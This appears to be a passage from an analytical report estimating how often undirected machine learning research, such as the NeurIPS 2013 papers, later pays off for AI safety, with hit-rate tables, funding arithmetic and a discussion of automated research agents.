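RLHF is the major exception, because it was designed as a safety method for reinforcement learning and remained in use after the change. When Hendrycks and Woodside wrote, OpenAI had already published its results from using RLHF on GPT-3, with a training algorithm from 2017. A safety researcher who had followed their reasoning in 2017 might have avoided the method that companies later used most. Hendrycks and Woodside hedged their forecast and gave no date or measure for scoring it.

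### Directions that disappeared into other fields

In July 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong published a history of AI safety as a table of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations. The writer sorted the events into 18 directions and separately counted how many preprints each year used phrases typical of a direction.

According to the writer, research directions rarely just end. Some grow, as interpretability and AI control have. Others become less prominent, as agent foundations did, or become part of ordinary machine learning. The main example of the last kind is reward modelling, which is now part of RLHF. Its last event in the table is from 2017, so someone reading only the list of events might conclude that researchers gave it up then, but the preprint counts suggest the opposite.

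| Search | Preprints in 2021 | Preprints in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward models and related terms | 25 | 1,777 | 71 times |
| Mechanistic interpretability and related terms | 69 | 657 | 9.5 times |
| AI safety as a whole, each paper counted once | 351 | 3,813 | 10.9 times |

The first row follows the descendant rule, since the search includes newer preference-training methods as well as reward models. The row shows how badly a search for an old name can mislead, but not that the research made anyone safer. The writer also asks who tracks a safety method's failures once people stop thinking of it as a safety topic.

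The history gives weaker support to the claim that research directions are absorbed more often than they die out. The writer names two that were absorbed, reward modelling and value learning, and two that faded. The writer also counts a direction as alive as long as preprints still match its search terms. That test is very easy to pass, because almost any phrase will turn up somewhere in hundreds of thousands of machine learning papers. A stricter test would be whether anyone still uses the direction's methods or results.

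The writer acknowledges other weaknesses. The number of events recorded for a direction reflects how much the writer collected, and the writer searched recent years in much more detail than early ones. The preprint searches became broader over time, which exaggerated some of the growth. Removing the word "interpretability" from one search cut its count severalfold, because the word is used throughout machine learning. The writer also warns that any explanation of why a direction rose or fell is interpretation.

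Funding data, for example, are collected unevenly. The table lists about $1 million in grants for interpretability out of $764 million in total, but this understates spending on the area. Grants exclude what companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own interpretability teams, and the writer counts a $50 million investment in the company Goodfire separately.

The counts allow a rough check of Critch's forecasts of neglect. He expected preference learning to have all the progress it needed by 2030, and its enormous growth fits that. He expected the neglect of interpretability to fall from 6 to 2, one of the two largest drops in his table. Papers on it have multiplied, but only about as fast as papers on AI safety in general, and the disputes over sparse autoencoders show that a field can produce many papers without much agreement that it has progressed. He expected almost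 no improvement for agent foundations. That pessimism looks justified, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that he thought produced about half of the world's progress in the area, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

The history covers only directions that people already regarded as part of AI safety and that were prominent enough to list. It omits undirected ideas that never reached safety researchers, so the share of listed directions that survived doesn't measure how often undirected machine learning research pays off for safety.

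### An experiment on predicting results

Critch and Hendrycks forecast the fate of whole fields over many years, and nobody tracked whether they were right. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a much more controlled test on a smaller question. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers that had compared both on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict which idea had done better on more of the benchmarks. A pair might be two methods for getting a language model to break its rules.

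Twenty-five researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics including alignment and reasoning, tried to pick the winner from pairs of research ideas. Most had published on their topic. Each read descriptions of the ideas without the results and spent about nine minutes on a pair. A majority of the five chose the winner in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, but probably not much.

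Wen and colleagues also report a higher score, 60.0%, from taking the best expert in each topic, but they chose that expert after seeing the answers. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts' guesses overlapped somewhat, which would lower that figure, but 60% is still no evidence of skill.

On average, the experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. This is only a little above chance, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with theirs about 69% of the time. The judgments the experts did share did not help them. Mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the more elaborate idea when the simpler one worked better.

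A language model did better than the experts after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Before this training, it had done no better than chance. With a tool for finding related papers, the trained model chose the winner in 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. This gap suggests that the experts' pairs were unusually hard, so the experts might have done better on the rest. The model scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which makes it less likely that its training data contained the answers.

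Choosing between two published ideas may also be harder than rejecting a hopeless one. Hopeless ideas seldom get into conference papers, but a grant committee sees a wider range and may find some applications easy to turn down. In other ways the experiment was easier than judging safety payoffs, because the descriptions were detailed, the outcome was a benchmark score, and the result already existed. Someone predicting a payoff for safety must also guess who will use the idea, whether the danger will still exist by then, and what harm the idea will do elsewhere.

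Even a reviewer with useful predictive ability would struggle to find rare successes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas will pay off, and a reviewer accepts 64% of these and rejects 64% of the others. The reviewer accepts about 6 ideas that will pay off and 356 that won't, so only 1.8% of the accepted ideas succeed, compared with 1% of all the ideas. The reviewer also rejects about 4 of the 10 ideas that would have succeeded.

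### How far to trust the experts

Reviewers of machine learning papers also disagree a great deal. Hendrycks and Woodside describe an experiment at a leading conference in 2014 in which two committees independently judged the same papers. One committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77.5% if both had chosen at random. Another analysis found that reviewers' scores at a 2020 conference were only very weakly related to later citations, after allowing for whether a paper had been accepted. Hendrycks and Woodside add that people often cannot explain why a deep learning method works even after it has succeeded, so predicting success must be even harder.

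Experts also have a stake in the answer. Critch noted which of the papers he recommended were his own, and he gave agent foundations, a field he had worked in, only 3 for helpfulness, so he was not simply promoting his past work. But his highest scores went to areas that suited the agenda he had just spent two years writing. Christiano and Shah, who defended preference learning, had both worked on it. This doesn't show that any of them was biased, since people work on what they think is important. But agreement among people who chose the same field is weak evidence that the field is useful.

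Hindsight also makes old judgements hard to check fairly. A reader who knows about ChatGPT will notice Critch's footnote about preference learning and may overlook his less successful remarks. The LessWrong history has this problem throughout, because its author chose the directions and their labels in 2026, knowing which had become important.

Forecasts about whole areas seem more trustworthy than forecasts about single ideas. Critch could see that advertisers and AI companies wanted preference learning, and he did not have to know which version would work. This makes experts more useful for predicting which areas will grow than for choosing projects within them. Predicting growth does not settle whether it will make AI safer, which is the question the experts here disagreed on most.

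Better records may improve forecasts of single experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that AI systems doing research waste much of their computing time on ideas that don't improve the score, and asks models to estimate the score in advance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to choose between two ideas, using much smaller models than Wen and colleagues did. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests models on more than 2,600 experiments from nine research settings. Giving a model what researchers had learned from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. When the models chose which experiments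 to run, lessons from the same setting raised the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

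## What hit rate the numbers allow

No published study seems to have measured a hit rate for undirected machine learning research. Of the closest studies, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, but it tracks papers, authors and citations, not effects on safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 safety papers, but it excludes any paper that did not give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, so it can't show how often undirected work succeeds.

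Public records still allow a rough estimate. The one here is an original calculation, not a published finding, and some of its inputs are guesses.

### One conference from 2013

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, then called NIPS), one of the field's leading conferences, accepted 360 of 1,420 submissions in 2013, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2013 Venue Overview*. Durusau (2013), in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems 26*, also counted 360 on the day the conference ended. The titles in NeurIPS's *Downloads 2013* range from music recommendation and object detection to telling mixed smells apart.

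Hardly any of this can have been safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that even in 2020, safety made up only 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences. At that rate, about two of the 360 papers would be on safety, too few to matter here.

The estimate also requires a list of the research that safety teams rely on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's technical plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, and has a long reference list. Only one of the 360 papers (0.28%) is on that list. That paper, by Tomas Mikolov and four colleagues, is about representing words and phrases as vectors and is a companion to the word-vector research described earlier.

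Even that one is a doubtful payoff. Safety teams don't use the 2013 vectors in their original form, and people often cite a paper just to acknowledge an earlier idea. The cohort therefore has at most one success under the direct-use rule.

The reference list is a poor guide to descendants. It includes the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, the 2017 paper that brought influence functions into modern machine learning, and recent work on sparse autoencoders. It omits the older undirected work behind those methods: Akrour's early experiments with human comparisons, Hampel's influence functions, and Olshausen and Field's sparse codes. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does cite Akrour's group, along with the 1952 formula for comparisons. A single list can evidently miss an ancestor, so the high figure for the descendant rule has to be a guess.

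Ten papers seems generous. Arts and Melluso reported that up to 65% of the patents that drew on science cited no papers, which would justify roughly tripling the count. Raising it further, to ten, allows for ideas that reached safety teams through several intermediate papers. The high figure for the guidance rule is 20, based on the further guess that another ten papers changed somebody's decision without leaving a descendant.

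The low figure is zero under all three rules. The word-vector paper has no clear descendant by the test used earlier, and no safety decision is known to have depended on any of the 360.

A different list would give different numbers. Shah and colleagues think very powerful AI may arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers could quickly add to today's systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define safety much more broadly, and the largest group of papers in their review deals with noisy data and outliers, a common subject in ordinary machine learning. Under that definition, many papers from 2013 might count. DeepMind's list dates from April 2025, a little over eleven years after the conference, so if payoffs take ten years on average, about a third of them were still to come.

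The net-effect rule doesn't give even a range of hit rates, because it needs estimates of benefit and harm for every paper, and people can't agree on these even for RLHF. One paper can also outweigh the rest of its cohort. Shah and colleagues again cite only one paper from the 2012 conference, the one on AlexNet. If that paper brought dangerous AI closer by even a few months, the harm could exceed the safety benefits of everything else accepted that year. But the paper's net effect might be small if another team would have started the deep learning boom soon afterwards.

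### From papers to subfields

The hit rate for the same cohort is much higher when counted by method or subfield instead of by paper. Paper Copilot has no topic categories for the 2013 conference, so this example uses an invented grouping of 60 methods with six papers each and 12 subfields with 30 papers each. A method or subfield succeeds if at least one of its papers does.

A single success makes the rate 1 in 60 for methods and 1 in 12 for subfields. With more successes, some will fall into the same group. If ten successes are scattered at random, the chance that a particular subfield has none of them is about (11/12)¹⁰, or 42%, so about 58% of subfields have at least one. The table gives the high figures, and the low figure is zero throughout.

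| Rule | Successful papers, high guess | Rate for papers | Rate for methods | Rate for subfields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-use rule | 1 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Descendant rule | 10 | 2.8% | 15% | 58% |
| Guidance rule | 20 | 5.6% | 29% | 82% |

So the same 360 papers can yield a rate of 0.3% or 82% with no error in either figure. The rate for subfields also depends heavily on how the successes are spread. If all 20 successes under the guidance rule came from one subfield, the rate for papers would still be 5.6%, but the rate for subfields would drop from 82% to 8%. Some clustering is likely in practice, because papers on learning from people or on explaining networks have a much better chance of helping with safety than papers on music recommendation.

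The hit rate could also be calculated per submission. Reviewers had rejected 1,060 papers before the cohort began. If none of those ever helped with safety, one success would be a rate of 0.07%, a quarter of the rate for accepted papers.

### One success, or none

The hit rate can be above zero even if none of *n* papers has paid off. If each paper has the same chance *p* of paying off, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so someone who has seen none can reasonably rule it out. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

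DeepMind's list has no papers from the 2013 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which accepted 283 according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2013 Venue Overview*, so the upper limit on the hit rate is 3/283, or 1.1%. The list also has none of the 411 papers in Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2014 Venue Overview*, which gives a limit of 0.7%. If the word-vector paper doesn't count, the limit for NIPS 2013 is 0.8%.

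Silva had the same problem with a different question. None of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in the abstract, and Silva gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.18%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.14%, which is close to Silva's but slightly less cautious.

One success is hardly more informative than none. For 1 in 360, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%, a thirtyfold range. The rate also depends on the year chosen. Someone hoping for a high rate could pick the 2012 or 2013 conference, while a sceptic could pick 2014 or 2015 and report no successes. Combining NIPS 2013, ICML 2013 and NIPS 2014 gives 1 success in 1,054 papers, or 0.09%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.5%.

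These intervals account only for luck in which papers succeeded, not for payoffs that the reference list missed, which are probably the larger source of error. Even the high guess of ten descendants, at 2.8%, is outside the interval for a single success.

A larger cohort would make the estimate less dependent on luck. Ten successes in 3,600 papers would give the same rate of 0.28%, with an interval from about 0.15% to 0.5%. Collecting that many papers is easy because Hugging Face hosts NeurIPS papers from 2013 with their abstracts. Classifying them is also much easier than it used to be. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. In the first step, which picked out papers about safety or ethics, a second model's labels matched the original model's 98% of the time.

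That accuracy is too low when successes are this rare. A scorer that wrongly passed only 1% of the failures would report about 36 false successes alongside the 10 real ones, so people would have to check every claimed payoff by hand. The model would also need to search the later literature, because an abstract from 2013 can't show who used the idea afterward.

### How safety-directed research compares

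A funder choosing between directed and undirected research needs both hit rates. Nobody seems to have measured either, though there are some counts of how much safety research exists.

Silva found 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all papers that year. Silva counted only research on making highly capable systems safe and put general reliability in a separate class. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted a different collection of 6,442 papers by keyword, classing 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

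For a rough comparison, DeepMind's reference list includes six papers from NeurIPS 2020. Two have a fairly clear safety aim. One is about inferring people's preferences from their choices, and the other is about keeping an agent safe while it explores. If both are among Silva's 34, the rate for safety-directed papers is 2 in 34, or 6%, with an interval from about 2% to 19%. If the other four were undirected, the rate for undirected papers is 4 in the roughly 1,900 other papers at the conference, or 0.2%. That is close to the 0.28% for 2013, and it makes the directed rate nearly 30 times the undirected rate.

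This rate almost certainly overstates how well safety-directed research has done. A review of safety techniques will cite safety papers to describe the field, whether or not anyone uses their methods. Anca Dragan co-wrote both the DeepMind review and one of the two papers. The 34 papers also leave out a lot of work that failed elsewhere. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, note that a considerable amount of safety research appears only as preprints, blog posts or comments, and that some organisations choose not to publish most of theirs. Adding the failed attempts to the denominator would lower the rate.

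Dividing by all 2,182 safety papers would be unfair in the other direction. About 59% of them are from 2025, so most came too late for a review published that April. The safety literature is growing so fast that a low rate for the whole collection would mean very little.

The directed rate also depends heavily on the kind of safety research. Interpretability accounts for 35% of Silva's safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) for 19%, and alignment training for 18%. Only 2 papers are on AI control, the design of safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them. Yet Shah and colleagues name control as one of the two most concrete approaches available for arguing that a possibly misaligned model is safe. Control's hit rate per paper would be very high, mainly because its researchers publish elsewhere or because Silva's models classed their papers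 under another heading.

Agent foundations is at the other extreme, with 37 papers. Shah and colleagues leave it out of their plan, along with the science of deep learning, much of which is curiosity-driven, because they aren't yet confident that either will add value. They would welcome evidence that either is useful. So at least one large safety team has applied the same test to a directed field and an undirected one.

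### When a low rate is worth paying for

A funder should care about the hit rate only as one part of a larger calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the average value of a success after subtracting any harm, *c* the cost of an attempt, and *a* the chance that somebody would have done the work anyway. The expected value that each unit of money adds is

*p* × *V* × (1 − *a*) / *c*.

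Suppose 6% of directed attempts and 0.3% of undirected ones succeed, a twentyfold gap. These rates are rounded from the uncertain figures above and are meant only to illustrate how the other terms matter. The table shows how much more valuable an undirected success would have to be than a directed one for the two kinds of research to be equally good uses of money.

| Assumption | How many times as valuable an undirected success must be |
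|---|---|
| Everything else is equal | 20 |
| An undirected attempt costs a tenth as much | 2 |
| 90% of undirected work would happen anyway, and 30% of directed work | 140 |
| Both of the last two | 14 |

The cost of an attempt makes the largest difference here, and it favours undirected research if undirected attempts are cheaper. The chance that the work would happen anyway usually counts against funding it. NeurIPS accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, nearly 15 times as many as in 2013. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* attributes part of AI research's growth to more government support and funding. A safety funder who pays for one more paper on a popular subject probably adds very little, because somebody else was about to write it. The case is much better for funding a researcher with an odd question that no company or ordinary grant committee will pay for. This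 is a reason to fund particular neglected projects, which a general defence of curiosity doesn't identify.

The value of rare successes is harder to judge. Nanda's team at DeepMind conceded that a few enormous successes might account for most of the value of basic science, and a cohort like this one is too small to test that. Suppose that one undirected paper in 10,000 is worth as much as 10,000 ordinary successes. If an ordinary success is worth 1 unit, these rare papers add an average of 1 unit per paper published, while ordinary successes, at a rate of 0.3%, add 0.003. Nearly all the value then comes from the rare papers, and a cohort of 360 has only a 3.5% chance of containing one. By the rule of three, a scorer would need about 30,000 papers for a 95% chance of seeing one.

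So a low hit rate neither refutes nor supports the defence of curiosity, since a scorer could find no enormous successes in 360 papers whether or not such successes exist. Anyone who relies on them has to argue from other evidence, such as the history of science, where the famous cases are a biased sample.

Enormous harms are just as easy to miss. If one paper in 10,000 speeds up dangerous AI by a year, that could cancel the benefit of the rare successes. AlexNet shows that a single conference paper can have consequences on that scale. In most other fields, a funder can treat a failed project as only a loss of money. With undirected machine learning research, *V* might be negative, in which case a higher hit rate for adoption would make things worse.

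### Cheaper attempts

AI agents are starting to change what a research attempt involves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that propose and then improve methods for reducing known faults in a model, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Before any of these agents proposes a method, four "librarian" agents search the literature at the same time. One looks for general methods of making a trained model safer, one for methods aimed at the particular fault, one for why the fault arises and how people measure it, and one for recent related work. For each method they find, they write a short guide with the main idea, when the method would or wouldn't help, and the steps and settings needed to repeat it. The research agents can consult and add to this survey as they work.

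This could make it much easier to retry a forgotten idea. A paper may stay neglected for decades partly because nobody with the right problem has read it, and the librarians' job is to read. Their searches might raise the share of old undirected work that eventually proves useful. But the searches start from a known fault, so they will mostly find work that already looks relevant and would probably miss a paper on mixed smells.

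It is uncertain how much agents will reduce the cost of an attempt, and people may still have to check the results. Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 to run and $2,000 to check, and agents cut the running cost to $1,000. The running cost falls tenfold, but the total falls only fourfold, from $12,000 to $3,000. At a hit rate of 0.3%, the cost of a success drops from $4 million to $1 million. But if the agents' ideas succeed only a quarter as often, each success costs $4 million again.

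Using agents to make many low-cost attempts may also favour directed research. These agents work by repeatedly improving a score, so somebody first has to define the fault and a way to measure it, much as in the proxy tasks that Nanda's team recommends. Open-ended research has no score to improve, and a human researcher would still have to notice that a result was interesting. But if agents take over most of the well-defined problems, people may be left with those for which nobody can yet write down a theory of change.

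Hit rates from 2013 will be a poor guide to research done by agents. A conference paper then took months of work and had passed peer review, whereas an agent may try and drop many ideas in one run. It will make more sense to count attempts than papers, and most attempts will fail. If laboratories recorded every method their agents tried, including those that failed, they would have the complete denominator that all the earlier estimates lack.
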